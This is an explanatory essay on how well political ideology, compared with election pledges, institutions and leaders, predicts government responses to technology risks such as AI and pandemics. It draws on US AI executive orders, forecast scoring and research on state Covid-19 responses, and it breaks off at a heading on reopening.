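# How reliably political ideology predicts government responses to emerging technology risks

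## What counts as a government response, and how a prediction is tested

People often use political ideology to forecast what a government will do about a dangerous technology. They expect a party that distrusts the state to leave the technology's makers alone, and one that trusts the state to restrain them. American policy on artificial intelligence (AI) fitted that expectation at first but later became harder to classify. The Republican Party (2024) promised in its platform to repeal "Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation". Donald Trump repealed many of Biden's AI guardrails within hours of returning to office, as O'Brien recounts in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026). In June 2026 he signed an order letting the government examine the most advanced AI models for up to 30 days before release if their developers agree.

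Tech Brew, in *Governments are backing off AI safety concerns* (2025), had described the new administration as "widely expected" to put innovation ahead of regulation. Most people who held that view never said exactly what they expected the administration to do, so it is hard to tell whether the June order proved them wrong.

### Ideology, platforms and catastrophe

In forecasting, ideology means a government's or party's general stance on the role of the state, usually placed on a left–right scale. A party platform, called a manifesto in many countries, is the written programme on which the party campaigns. A platform can include promises that the party's ideology would not predict. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to slash regulations that stifle innovation, but also promised tariffs, a missile shield over the whole country and a naval blockade against fentanyl. Someone who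 knew only that the party wanted a smaller state would have predicted the pledge on regulation but not the blockade. This matters for technology because officials can treat the same AI model as a commercial product or as a weapon, and one ideology can favour both leaving products alone and tightly controlling weapons.

A catastrophic technology risk is the chance that a technology will cause mass death or lasting large-scale harm. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, discuss nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters together. Natural pandemics are not strictly a technology risk, but governments face many of the same choices in dealing with them. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports prevention, without relying on longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now. If they are right,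 governments of very different ideologies have a reason to act. That gives us some reason to expect ideology to matter less here than it does over taxes, although governments often don't act on the reasons they have.

A party's statements, its voters' opinions and a government's actions are also separate matters, but writers often use evidence about one as evidence about another. The American party platforms differed clearly in 2024. According to GZERO Media's comparison, the Democrats called for regulation to catch up with innovation, while the Republicans promised repeal. Fortune (2024) reported that July that AI was not yet a top concern for voters. And government actions did not divide neatly by party. In February 2025 Tech Brew reported that Britain, then under a centre-left government, and the European Union were easing off on AI safety at the same time as Washington.

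### The four dimensions of a response

A government response is an official act on a risk, or a decision not to act. Responses differ in direction (more or less control of the technology), timing, strength (how much the government demands, and from how many firms) and legal form. The main legal distinction is between binding measures, which the state can enforce, and voluntary measures, which firms may decline.

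In an invented example, a right-wing government has promised to cut red tape. Biologists warn that companies selling made-to-order DNA could unwittingly supply someone building a dangerous virus. Fourteen months later, the health minister publishes a voluntary code that asks the companies to check every order and every customer. The left-wing government next door passes a law requiring the same checks five months after the warning. Before any of this, a forecaster had written that the right-wing government "will not regulate DNA sales".

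The forecast was wrong about direction, because the government moved towards control, but right about legal form, because no company has a new legal duty. It also looks fairly accurate on timing, if the forecaster meant that the right would be slower than the left. Strength is harder to judge. The code's standards are as strict as those in the neighbour's law, so on paper the forecast was wrong, but if half the companies ignore the code, the forecaster could reasonably argue that it was right.

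Readers of the real order of June 2026 disagreed in much the same way. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) treated it as a change of course, while the law firm Lathrop GPM told clients that it reinforced the administration's position against excessive regulation. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the order is a shift when judged by direction and a continuation when judged by legal form. Its strength varied separately from its direction and legal form. Tech Policy Press reported that a May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model and that the signed text cut this to 30, but both versions ruled out mandatory licensing. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president still praised working with AI companies over regulating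 them when the White House unveiled a further order and an accord with industry in September 2026.

Ideology can affect how people view a policy's legal form, as well as its content. In the Washington Examiner's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, objected to Biden's order partly because the White House "should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree". Someone with that objection might accept similar rules from Congress.

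### Rival predictors

An institutional constraint is a rule or division of power that limits what a government can do, regardless of its preferences. Courts, second chambers and federalism all impose such limits, as do veto players, the people or bodies that must agree to a policy change. Presidential orders are also constrained. The June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes its execution "subject to the availability of appropriations", which Congress controls. A forecaster who relies on constraints expects left and right governments in the same system to adopt policies that are closer together than their platforms were.

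Reasons-responsiveness is the tendency of officials to change policy when they receive new evidence or arguments. A forecaster who relies on it spends less time on the platform and more on what officials are about to learn. For instance, plans for the June order came after the AI company Anthropic announced a model that could apparently find security holes in the world's software. This suggests that officials responded to evidence, though lobbying or alarm alone could have led to the same plans.

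The leader effect is the part of a policy outcome that would have differed under another leader of the same party in the same office. Nobody can observe this effect directly, because nobody can see what the other leader would have done. For example, O'Brien reports that Trump called off a signing ceremony in May because he disliked the draft. His personal judgment seems to have mattered, but another Republican president might also have called it off.

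These predictors overlap with ideology and with each other. Parties tend to choose leaders who share their views. Fortune traced the AI views of JD Vance, Trump's running mate in 2024, partly to ties with Silicon Valley figures who wanted to limit regulation. Ideology also affects how people interpret evidence. An official who expects regulation to fail may take a near-accident as proof that firms can cope, while a colleague from the other party draws the opposite conclusion. Over a longer period, a party that keeps winning can appoint judges and rewrite procedures, so some of the constraints on a government today result from the ideology of past governments.

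A researcher who attributes to party everything that varies with it will overstate the role of ideology. But holding the leader and the officials' beliefs fixed will understate that role, because ideology affects government responses partly through leaders and beliefs.

### Causes and useful predictors

A factor is a cause of a government's response if changing the factor would change the response. It is a useful predictor if knowing it improves a forecast, whether or not it is a cause. A leaked draft of an order, for example, is an excellent predictor of the order but need not have caused it. Ideology could have a real influence on policy and still be of little use to a forecaster. For instance, it might make right-wing governments slower to regulate but also quicker to see a security threat, and these two effects could offset each other.

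Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, argues that researchers in many fields confuse the two, and assume that a model with high explanatory power must also predict well. Part of the argument is a standard piece of statistics. The expected squared error of a prediction for a new case has three components:

expected error = variance of the outcome + bias² + variance of the estimate

The variance of the outcome is the noise that would remain even with a perfect model. Bias comes from having the wrong model, and the variance of the estimate comes from fitting the model on a limited sample. A researcher who wants to explain tries mainly to reduce bias. A forecaster wants to reduce the total error and will accept some bias in exchange for a larger fall in variance, which is why a wrong model sometimes predicts better than the correct one. If ideology, institutions, evidence and leaders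 all matter, for example, a model containing all of them has too many quantities to estimate from ten governments, and a crude rule that ignores most of them may well predict better.

*The perils of policy by p-value* (Ward, Greenhill and Bakke, 2010) found that large statistical studies of civil war had produced many statistically significant results but little accurate guidance about when conflict would begin. *Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013), a post on the forecasting blog Predictive Heuristics, gives the example of a model that, at one alarm threshold, correctly flagged 15 onsets of conflict and raised 245 false alarms, so fewer than 6 in 100 alarms were right. According to the post, structural variables, such as the share of a country that is mountainous, help a model reach significance but do little for forecasts over time, because they hardly change within a country. Counts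 of protests, which change from week to week, do better. Party ideology stays much the same between elections, so it might help to predict which governments will act and still be nearly useless for predicting when.

An average effect can also hide differences between countries. If party has a strong effect in ten countries and the reverse effect in ten others, the average across all twenty is zero. Radean and Beger (2025), in *Not so average after all*, advise researchers to report an effect for every case when the cases are of interest in themselves, as countries are, because the average may describe few of them.

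Prediction is still relevant to explanation. *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation* (2022) reviews the argument that a model that predicts badly is more likely to have missed something real, and that people should be careful with its explanations. If ideology never improved a forecast, we would start to doubt that it was a cause.

### Scoring a forecast

A test of whether ideology helps predict government responses needs a baseline for comparison, usually the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs in comparable cases. The Brier score measures how far a set of forecasts fell from the truth. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25.

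Suppose ten governments, five on the left and five on the right, face the same warning, and seven act. A forecaster who knows only the base rate gives each government a 0.7 chance of acting. The seven that act each add (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and the three that do not act each add (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, so the score is (0.63 + 1.47) ÷ 10 = 0.21.

A second forecaster also considers the governing party, and puts the probability of action at 0.9 for left-wing governments and 0.5 for right-wing ones. Suppose all five left-wing governments act and two of the five right-wing ones do. The squared error is 0.01 for each left-wing government and 0.25 for each right-wing one, so the average is (5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.25) ÷ 10 = 0.13. Knowing the party reduces the original error of 0.21 by 0.08, or 38 per cent.

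A small change in the results could erase that gain. If four governments on the left and three on the right had acted, the left would still have acted more often, but the party forecast would have scored 0.21, no better than the base rate. The table also includes a forecaster who is certain that the left always acts and the right never does.

| Forecast | Five on the left and two on the right act | Four on the left and three on the right act |
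|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for every government | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 for the left, 0.5 for the right | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 1 for the left, 0 for the right | 0.20 | 0.40 |

In the middle column, the forecaster who is always certain predicts eight governments out of ten correctly but scores only slightly better than someone who knows nothing about parties. The score penalizes confident errors heavily, as its inventor intended. Brier (1950) wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that a forecaster who gives only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

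Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, used an example of ten rain forecasts in which it rained three times. Forecasting the base rate of 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42, and the actual forecasts scored 0.19. Brier counted the error on "rain" and on "no rain" separately, so the modern equivalents are half as large, 0.21 and 0.095. Brier also pointed out that forecasters don't know the frequency in advance and have to estimate it from past records. For the ten governments, an estimate of 0.6 from earlier cases would have scored 0.22, compared with 0.21 for the actual rate, so a slightly wrong base rate makes the score only slightly worse.

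### Why catastrophic risks are hard to test

Weather forecasters get a new case every day, but governments seldom face a warning of technological catastrophe, and a study would be lucky to find ten comparable cases. Even ten are too few to settle much. If party made no difference, the three governments that did nothing in the example would all be on the right about one time in twelve by chance. When an outcome is rare, the score also barely separates good forecasts from bad ones. For an event that happens in 2 per cent of cases, a forecaster who always says 2 per cent scores 0.0196, and one who always says it is impossible scores 0.02.

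The base rate can depend on which cases a forecaster treats as comparable. According to a commentary from the University of Cambridge, governments more often than not fail to imagine how worst cases could happen, let alone plan for them, except in national defence. A forecaster who counts plans made in advance will therefore start from a low rate of action, while one who counts what governments do once a danger is visible may start from a much higher rate. Both could call their figure the base rate for catastrophic risk.

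Outcomes are often unclear as well. When a government acts and no disaster follows, the action may have worked or the danger may have been small. Many predictions of disaster are warnings about what will happen if nobody acts, so a warning that leads a government to prevent the disaster will look like a failed forecast in the records.

Hindsight also makes vague forecasts hard to test. Once people know what a government did, they easily remember having expected it, and if a forecast doesn't state which dimension of the response it predicts, they can choose the one that fits. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wrote that "muscular intervention" in AI was unlikely under Trump "for now", and added that the politics were fluid. That was a reasonable description of the mood, but it can't be scored as a forecast because it has no probability or deadline, and readers could disagree about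 whether a voluntary 30-day review is muscular. A version that could be scored might give a 10 per cent chance that, before the end of 2026, federal law requires developers to submit frontier models (the most capable AI models of the time) for testing before release.

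## How far party control and election promises predict ordinary policy

Political scientists have spent half a century testing whether the party in power affects taxes, benefits and pollution limits. Governments set these policies every year but seldom face a warning of catastrophe, and parties have had generations to take sides on them. If ideology predicts little about these policies, a forecaster has less reason to rely on it for a technology that hardly came up at the last election.

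### Partisan theory and the median voter

Partisan theory holds that parties in office serve their own voters. In its best-known statement, the political scientist Douglas Hibbs argued in 1977 that economic policy under left and right governments broadly follows the interests of their "class-defined core political constituencies" (quoted in Haselmayer and Horn, *(When) Do Parties Affect Economic Inequality?*). *Does the Left Spend More?* (Magkonis, Zekente and Logothetis, 2021) summarises Hibbs as arguing that working-class voters support the left because it favours low unemployment, while people with financial investments support the right because it favours low inflation. To forecast a policy from this theory, you work out who votes for the party and what would benefit them.

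Competition for votes pushes parties toward the same policy. Suppose 101 voters each have a preferred level of spending, one at every whole number from 0 to 100. If the left offers 70 and the right offers 40, everyone below 55 prefers the right, which wins. The left can win the next election by offering 55, the right can answer with 48, and the contest ends only when both parties offer 50, the level the middle voter wants. This is the median voter theorem. As *Macroeconomics and Politics* explains, two parties that care only about holding office will follow the same policy in office, so knowing which one won does not help a forecaster predict policy.

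Real parties don't converge completely, because candidates can't predict exactly where the middle voter stands and many want to change policy as well as win. The practical question is how much the parties' policies still differ when they compete for votes.

### When a change of government changes nothing

Parties that want different policies may still be unable to enact them. George Tsebelis argued in 2002 that policy tends to be more stable when more veto players have to agree to a change and when their ideologies are further apart.

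In a hypothetical country, rules on a technology can range from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a ban). The lower house drafts each law, and the senate and the president must both agree to it. The senate prefers rules at 3 and the president prefers 7. Each accepts any law at least as close to its preference as the rules already in force.

Those rules are at 5. The senate will therefore accept anything from 1 to 5, and the president anything from 5 to 9, so 5 is the only level both accept. An election then gives a stricter party control of the lower house, which wanted 4 and now wants 6. The law stays at 5, as it would even if the lower house had swung from 0 to 10.

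If the country instead starts with no rules, as it often does with a new technology, the senate accepts anything from 0 to 6, the president accepts anything, and the lower house gets the policy it wants.

| Rules already in force | New law if the lower house wants 4 | New law if the lower house wants 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 4 | 6 |

In the bottom row both parties regulate, so knowing which one won helps predict the strength of the law but not its direction. But if the president wanted no rules, nothing would pass under either party. A forecaster needs to know the existing rules and the position of whoever is least willing to change them, and may not be able to infer either from the winning party's ideology.

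### The record on left and right

*Left-right party ideology and government policies* (Imbeau, Pétry and Lamari, 2001) pooled 693 estimates, from 43 studies, of the correlation between governments' left–right make-up and their policies. The average correlation was not significantly different from zero. However, the paper also identified conditions that made support for partisan theory, which holds that the parties in government affect policy, much more likely. This suggests that the average combined some real effects with many cases where there was no effect.

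A later review by Magkonis and colleagues covered the narrower subject of public spending, collecting 800 estimates of its link with ideology from 28 papers published between 1992 and 2018. They found that left-wing governments spend slightly more. They estimated that a well-designed study would find a partial correlation (the correlation that remains after allowing for other factors) of between 0.02 and 0.09, depending on how it measured ideology. Even at 0.09, ideology accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation that those other factors leave unexplained. Such a weak correlation would barely improve a forecast, although even a small share of a national budget is a lot of money. On the military, left-wing governments spent less.

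*The impact of partisanship in the era of retrenchment* (Bandau and Ahrens, 2020) covers 106 tests of party effects on the welfare state, drawn from 63 studies of the period since 1973. The expected party effect appeared in 35 tests, no effect in 64, and the reverse in 7, with left-wing governments cutting more than right-wing ones. If party made no difference, chance would produce only about three significant results in the expected direction, so the 35 are hard to dismiss. They are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because most of the studies cover the same rich countries over much the same years.

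Researchers who measured the benefits people were legally entitled to were four times as likely to find a party effect as those who measured spending. Governments decide how generous unemployment benefit is, but spending on it also rises in a recession, when more people claim. Governments have even less control over the outcomes of their policies. Dynes and Holbein (2020) found in *Noisy Retrospection* that party control of American state governments had no clear and consistent effect on outcomes in the two to four years between elections. Party control therefore probably predicts a government's rules better than it predicts their effects.

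In the newest of these reviews, published in September 2025, Haselmayer and Horn examined 393 results on economic inequality from 43 papers and found that 63 per cent showed no party effect. The chance of finding one rose sevenfold with certain research choices, such as measuring the incomes of the very rich and allowing several years for a government's policies to work. Leaving out statistical controls for welfare policy also made an effect more likely to appear, because holding welfare policy fixed removes one of the main ways a party could affect inequality. Haselmayer and Horn conclude that many studies underestimate the effect of parties. They make a good case that parties matter in the long run, but an effect that takes a decade to appear is little help in forecasting what a government will do next year.

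### Close elections in the American states

A party's effect on policy is hard to separate from that of the voters who elect it. A state with liberal voters may elect Democrats and pass liberal laws, but it might have passed the same laws under Republicans. Raw comparisons can even get the direction of a party's effect wrong. *Incremental Democracy* (Caughey, Warshaw and Xu 2017) shows that until the end of the twentieth century, states with Democratic governors had more conservative policies on average than states with Republican ones, and that conservative Southern Democrats only partly explain this pattern.

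A regression discontinuity design avoids this problem by comparing states where elections were very close. A state where the Democrat wins with 50.2 per cent of the vote is very like one where the Democrat loses with 49.8 per cent, except that their governors come from different parties, whereas a state where the Democrat gets 70 per cent differs in many ways from one where the Democrat gets 30 per cent. Researchers plot later policy against the Democratic share of the vote and fit one line to the narrow defeats and another to the narrow victories. The gap between the lines at 50 per cent is the estimated effect of party. Beland (2016) explains that this method removes worries about differences in the voters or in the quality of the candidates. It is valid only if nothing else changes suddenly at 50 per cent, and it provides little evidence about places where one party always wins easily.

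Caughey and colleagues applied this method to a scale of policy liberalism that combines nearly 150 state policies, from welfare payments to the death penalty, for every year from 1936 to 2014. The typical spread between states on the scale is about 0.9. Narrowly electing a Democratic governor moved a state about 0.03 in the liberal direction by the end of the governor's first year, and the effect was not much larger after four years. The effect was about 0.06 for elections since 1980. In recent years, electing a Democrat instead of a Republican has added about half a percentage point to the share of policies on which a state takes the liberal option, and a dollar or two to monthly welfare payments.

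Politicians of the two parties differ far more than their policies do. Using a common scale, Caughey and colleagues found that the gap between otherwise similar Democrats and Republicans in voting records and other measures of their positions was nearly a hundred times as large as the effect of party on policy. Anyone who forecasts policy from how politicians vote or talk will therefore expect much more change than usually occurs. Public opinion seems to be a useful alternative predictor. According to Political Science Now's *Policy Preferences and Policy Change*, the views of a state's residents predict later changes in its policies, and only a fraction of that effect comes through changes in the party in power.

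Party control can affect some policies more than its average effect across 150 policies would suggest. Johnson, Mitchell and Yamarik found that one party's control of both the legislature and the governorship made a significant difference to six of the ten state fiscal policies they examined.

Pollution is a closer comparison for technology risk than welfare, because a government has to decide how far to restrain firms whose activities may harm other people. Beland and Boucher (2015), in *Polluting Politics*, used close elections and federal air-quality data and found less air pollution under Democratic governors, mostly because of policies they enacted. Pacific Standard's *GOP*, an article about the study, adds that most of the change happened below the federal pollution limits. States with Democratic governors were more likely to go beyond what national law required. The governor's party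 affected the strength of the response, while national rules set a minimum for both parties.

Party also affects how strictly officials apply a law once it exists. In *Controlling the Regulators*, Bergquist used close elections to study enforcement of the Clean Air Act and found that party control of the governorship and party control of the legislature each affected it. But knowing that Democrats favour environmental protection does not always predict the direction of the effect. *The politics of environmental enforcement* (2019), which examines a federal law on waste, reports fewer inspections under Democratic governors than under Republican ones, although outside the South there was no such drop in punitive actions.

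### Election pledges

Election promises predict policy better than ideology does. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) checked more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in twelve countries. It counted a statement as a pledge only if someone could later establish whether it had been fulfilled, so it included promises such as cutting a tax rate from 20 to 15 per cent but not promises to show respect for families. Parties that reached office kept a clear majority of their pledges at least in part. In the United States, the president's party kept over 60 per cent.

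The preprint (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016) has more detail on a slightly smaller set of pledges. Governing parties kept 59 per cent of them at least partly, but the rate depended heavily on whether they shared power. British parties, which governed alone, kept 86 per cent. In Sweden, parties governing alone without a majority kept 87 per cent, and parties in a majority coalition kept 68 per cent.

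Parties in majority coalitions were less likely to keep a pledge than parties governing alone with a majority. After allowing for economic growth, time in office and other differences, their odds of keeping one (the chance of keeping it divided by the chance of not keeping it) were 0.34 times as high. If a party governing alone keeps 80 per cent of its pledges, its odds are 4 to 1. A similar party in a coalition would have odds of 1.36 to 1, which means keeping about 58 per cent. Within a coalition, the prime minister's party was more likely to keep its pledges than its partners were, but controlling the ministry responsible for a pledge gave a party no clear advantage.

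These results support only part of veto-player theory. Sharing power reduced the number of kept promises, but coalitions of parties with very different ideologies kept no fewer than coalitions of similar parties. Thomson and colleagues suggest that a party that blocks its partners isn't a true veto player, because it may be replaced in a new coalition. They also suggest that ideologically distant parties tend to make promises about different subjects, so each can get what it wants. Federalism and second chambers made no significant difference, although a sample of twelve countries could easily miss one. *Do regional governments fulfill fewer election promises than national governments?* offers some evidence that federalism matters, since parties in Quebec kept fewer pledges than Canada's federal parties, partly because the province shares money and powers with the federal government.

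Some of these promises would have come true whoever won. In Germany, 45 per cent of the pledges made by parties that ended up in opposition came true at least in part, for example because governing parties had promised similar things or because nobody objected. A pledge is useful as evidence only to the extent that it makes action more likely than it would have been anyway.

### Why a pledge says more than an ideology

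To turn its ideology into a particular law, a party has to decide that its general outlook applies to the subject, choose a measure, give it priority, and find the votes. If each step has a 70 per cent chance of going as the forecaster expects, the chance that all four do is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24 per cent. A specific pledge shows that the party has already taken most of these steps. If only the votes are still in doubt, the chance rises to 70 per cent.

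Governments never adopt most of the measures available to them. Suppose measures of some kind have a 5 per cent chance of adoption without a pledge and a 60 per cent chance with one. For the measures that the governing party has promised, a forecaster who ignores the pledges and always says 5 per cent can expect a Brier score of 0.54, where lower is better. One who says 60 per cent can expect 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from always saying 50 per cent. Pledges therefore help forecasters identify measures that a government might adopt, but are much less useful for predicting which of the promised measures it will adopt. Knowing a country's institutions helps with that prediction. A forecaster who gave every pledge by a British governing party an 86 per cent chance would have scored 0.12.

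A pledge can also help cause the action it predicts. Factions within a party fight to get their policies into the manifesto and will notice if the leaders drop them. But parties also promise things they have little chance of delivering. Thomson and colleagues point out that Republican platforms regularly promised a constitutional amendment to ban abortion, which would have needed unrealistically large majorities in Congress. How far a forecaster can trust a pledge therefore depends partly on who else has to agree. The Republican promise to repeal Biden's AI order was easy to keep because the new president could do it alone. Labour's 2024 promise of binding rules for developers of the most powerful AI models was also specific, but a government usually needs parliament to make rules binding.

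### Carrying the evidence over to new technologies

A pledge helps predict policy only on the subject it covers, and party platforms often contain little about new technologies. Neither of those AI promises would help forecast a government's response to an engineered virus, or to a serious accident with a model that did not exist when the party wrote its platform. In such cases the forecaster has to rely on ideology, which was the weaker predictor even on familiar subjects.

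There is reason to expect party effects to be even weaker for catastrophic risks. Partisan theory depends on a group of voters with a clear interest in the policy. Wenzelburger and Zohlnhöfer (2021), in *Bringing agency back into the study of partisan politics*, note that unstable class loyalties and changing party strategies already make it harder to assume that each party represents a fixed group. With a new technology, it may also be unclear which party's voters have more to lose. Bandau and Ahrens found stronger party effects for unemployment benefit and sick pay than for pensions. One explanation is that the poor are more likely to lose their jobs, while everyone grows old. Mass death from a pandemic or a weapon, like old age, is a risk for supporters of every party.

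Restrictions on a technology may hurt some companies, investors and regions more than others, and parties close to the groups hurt most have a reason to resist. Evidence on pollution suggests that parties can differ as a result, at least in how far they go beyond a common minimum. So ideology might predict how strong a government's rules are, even where nearly every government agrees that some rules are necessary.

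Judging by studies of government spending, a right-wing government is likely to do slightly less than a left-wing one if officials see the technology as a social problem, and slightly more if they see it as a military one. Spending is only loosely comparable to regulation, but a forecaster who doesn't know which view officials will take can't be sure whether the right-wing government will do more or less.

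### Whether polarisation has made party a better predictor

The older studies may describe a kind of politics that no longer exists. Caughey and colleagues found that party control had little effect on state policy between the 1930s and the 1980s, but a rapidly growing effect afterwards. In a model covering 49 states, the yearly effect of full party control after 1991 was about twice what it had been before. They illustrate the change with two cases. Democrats won full control of Ohio's state government in 1948 and passed no major liberal policies. Republicans completed their takeover of North Carolina's government in 2012, then cut unemployment insurance, repealed the estate tax, relaxed gun laws and tightened restrictions on abortion.

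Polarisation seems to be at least part of the explanation. The effect of party was larger in states where Democratic and Republican legislators voted further apart, and by the model's estimate it would be close to zero where the typical legislators of both parties agreed. This is good evidence that a party label has become more informative in the United States, and the effect may have grown since the data end in 2014. But even after doubling, the effect was small. In recent decades, a complete switch of party control moved a state's policies by only about a tenth of the typical difference between states.

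The trend may also be limited to America. Bandau and Ahrens found that party effects on welfare policy in rich democracies declined over time. Haselmayer and Horn found a similar decline in the party effects reported by studies of inequality, but it was not robust once they controlled for other differences between the studies.

The American results suggest that forecasters should give party labels more weight on a new technology as legislators' votes on it begin to split along party lines. Until then the label deserves little weight, because two parties can be bitterly opposed on abortion and taxes while their legislators still vote together on DNA screening or AI testing.

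## Party and policy in the first months of Covid-19

In March 2020 dozens of governments had to decide, within weeks of each other, how to respond to the same deadly virus. Their experts all had the same limited knowledge of it, and many urged them to keep people apart quickly. This is the closest thing we have to a controlled test of whether party affects the response to a catastrophe, with fifty American states and about thirty European countries as cases.

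American states are the easiest to compare, because the federal government left the hardest decisions to governors, who had similar emergency powers. The neighboring states of Kentucky and Tennessee reported their first cases a day apart. Kentucky's Democratic governor declared an emergency immediately and closed bars and restaurants on 16 March. Tennessee's Republican governor waited a week to declare an emergency and closed bars and restaurants on 22 March.

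Two states are weak evidence, though. The virus spread early in Seattle, San Francisco and New York, all in states with Democratic governors, so Democrats may have acted sooner simply because they had more cases.

### How quickly American governors acted

Adolph, Amano and colleagues (2020), in *Pandemic Politics*, recorded when each of the fifty states announced five kinds of social-distancing measure.

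| Measure | First state to act | States by 23 March | States by 6 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on gatherings (including recommendations) | 10 March | 44 | 49 |
| School closures | 12 March | 48 | 50 |
| Restaurant restrictions | 15 March | 42 | 49 |
| Closure of non-essential businesses | 19 March | 17 | 30 |
| Stay-at-home orders | 19 March | 13 | 38 |

They analysed the dates with event history analysis, a family of methods for studying how long something takes to happen. For each day, the method compares the states that adopt a measure with those still waiting, leaving out states that have already adopted it. The chance that a waiting state adopts the measure on a given day is called the hazard. States that never adopt it still provide information because they were waiting on every day of the study, whereas a simple average of adoption dates would have to leave them out.

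In the version that Adolph and colleagues used, the Cox model, the hazard has two parts:

hazard for a state on a given day = baseline for that day × effect of the state's characteristics

For each measure, all states share the same baseline, which can rise or fall freely from day to day. The characteristics were the governor's party, the number of confirmed cases in the state, income per person, population density and the share of neighbouring states that had already adopted the measure. The main analysis runs from 26 February, when the virus was first reported to be spreading within the United States, to 23 March, the day before President Trump began to argue for reopening the economy.

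Adolph and colleagues found that, on any given day, a Republican governor was about half as likely as an otherwise similar Democrat to announce a measure that the state did not yet have, which led to an average delay of 2.04 days. No other factor had as large an effect. Low population density delayed action by 1.1 days, and a lack of neighbouring states that had already acted delayed it by 0.9. The number of confirmed cases hardly mattered, since a state with 4 cases acted less than half a day later than one with 426. The party effect held in more than a dozen checks that added factors such as intensive-care beds, dependence on tourism and the share of residents who watched Fox News.

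In March 2020 nearly everyone was moving fast, so even a large difference in willingness to act produced only a short delay. If Democrats have a 50 per cent chance of acting each day and Republicans have a 25 per cent chance, they wait two and four days on average, a gap of two days. If the chances are 10 and 5 per cent, they wait ten and twenty days, a gap of ten days, even though Democrats are still twice as likely to act each day.

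The small effect of case counts excludes anything that alarmed all the governors at once, such as the news from Italy or the rising national death toll, because the model includes those influences in the baseline. So although party was the best predictor of the differences between states, it did not necessarily matter more than the evidence in getting states to act at all.

Some Republican governors acted earlier than the average for their party. Ohio and Massachusetts, which both had Republican governors, were the first two states to restrict restaurants, and Ohio was also the first to limit gatherings.

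### Timing and direction

A two-day delay is statistically clear but small compared with the full range of dates. The first and last states to close schools did so twenty days apart, and the first and last stay-at-home orders issued by 6 April were eighteen days apart. But the full range makes the party effect look a little too small, because a few late states stretch it. The middle half of the states closed their schools between 13 and 16 March, so a two-day delay could move a state from near the front of that group to near the back.

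Party was much less useful for predicting whether a state would act. Every state, including all 26 with Republican governors, closed its schools or advised districts to do so. Stay-at-home orders divided the parties more. By 6 April, 21 of the 24 Democratic governors and 17 of the 26 Republican governors had issued a mandatory statewide order. A forecaster who knew in advance only that 76 per cent of states would issue an order would have had a Brier score of 0.18. Even knowing the exact rate for each party would have lowered the score only to 0.17, an improvement of about 7 per cent.

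Responses also differed in strength, since states without an order usually had weaker measures. But most Republican governors did not leave people alone in the emergency, contrary to the common expectation of small-government conservatives.

### Two days or 2.7

Some accounts put the Republican delay at 2.7 days instead of two. The University of Washington publicised the larger figure when the research first appeared as a preprint. That figure combines the effects of a Republican governor and a high Trump vote. In the preprint, the governor's party accounted for 1.68 days, and states at the 75th percentile of Trump vote share took another 0.99 days compared with those at the 25th.

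In the published article, the researchers dropped Trump's vote share from the main model and revised some of their data. The governor's party alone then accounted for 2.04 days, the "two days" they cite in later work. The increase from 1.68 may partly reflect voters, because Republican governors tend to have Republican voters and the main model no longer separates the two. When the researchers added the vote share back as a check, the governor's party still had a clear effect. A forecaster who knows only the governor's party should therefore use about two days, and 2.7 only for states where voters also lean heavily Republican.

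### What a few days cost

If infections double every T days, a delay of d days multiplies them by 2^(d/T). A two-day delay therefore makes the peak 59 per cent higher if the doubling time is three days, and 17 per cent higher if it is nine. Adolph and colleagues give three days as typical of uncontrolled spread and nine once distancing is in place, so the 59 per cent figure is probably closer for a state that had done nothing yet.

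Longer delays led to far more deaths. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, which models England's first wave, estimates that locking down a week earlier could have cut deaths up to 1 July 2020 from about 48,600 to 25,600, and that locking down a week later would have raised them to 132,800. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* also puts the number of lives saved by locking down a week earlier at about 23,000. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* estimates 34,000 lives saved by 1 June, assuming voluntary distancing also began a week sooner. For the United States, the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* (2020) summarises a model by Pei and colleagues, who estimated that acting one to two weeks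 earlier would have prevented 55 per cent of reported deaths.

Spain recorded 23,467 deaths in the first 50 days of its epidemic. *Comparing the impact on COVID‐19 mortality of self‐imposed behavior change* estimates that a government shutdown two weeks earlier would have cut this to 3,487, and that purely voluntary changes begun equally early would have cut it to 11,430. Both figures come from simulations. In both, timing mattered enormously, and it may have mattered even more than whether the changes were mandatory or voluntary.

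Several Republican governors relied on voluntary changes, arguing that residents would keep their distance without an order. They were partly right, because people stayed at home more even without an order. But mobile phone location data suggest that orders made a further difference. Stay-at-home orders reduced encounters with people from other households by about 25 per cent, based on comparing each county under an order with a weighted mix of counties without one, chosen to match how its residents had behaved beforehand. Counties where people kept further apart in March had slower growth in cases in early April, although those counties may also have differed in other ways.

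Public opinion alone also does not easily explain why some governors were slower to act. In a large survey in late April, 94 per cent of Americans approved of governments asking people to stay at home, and approval was at least 80 per cent in every state. Some people who approved of a request may not have wanted a legal order, but there was no popular revolt to explain the delay.

### Reopening

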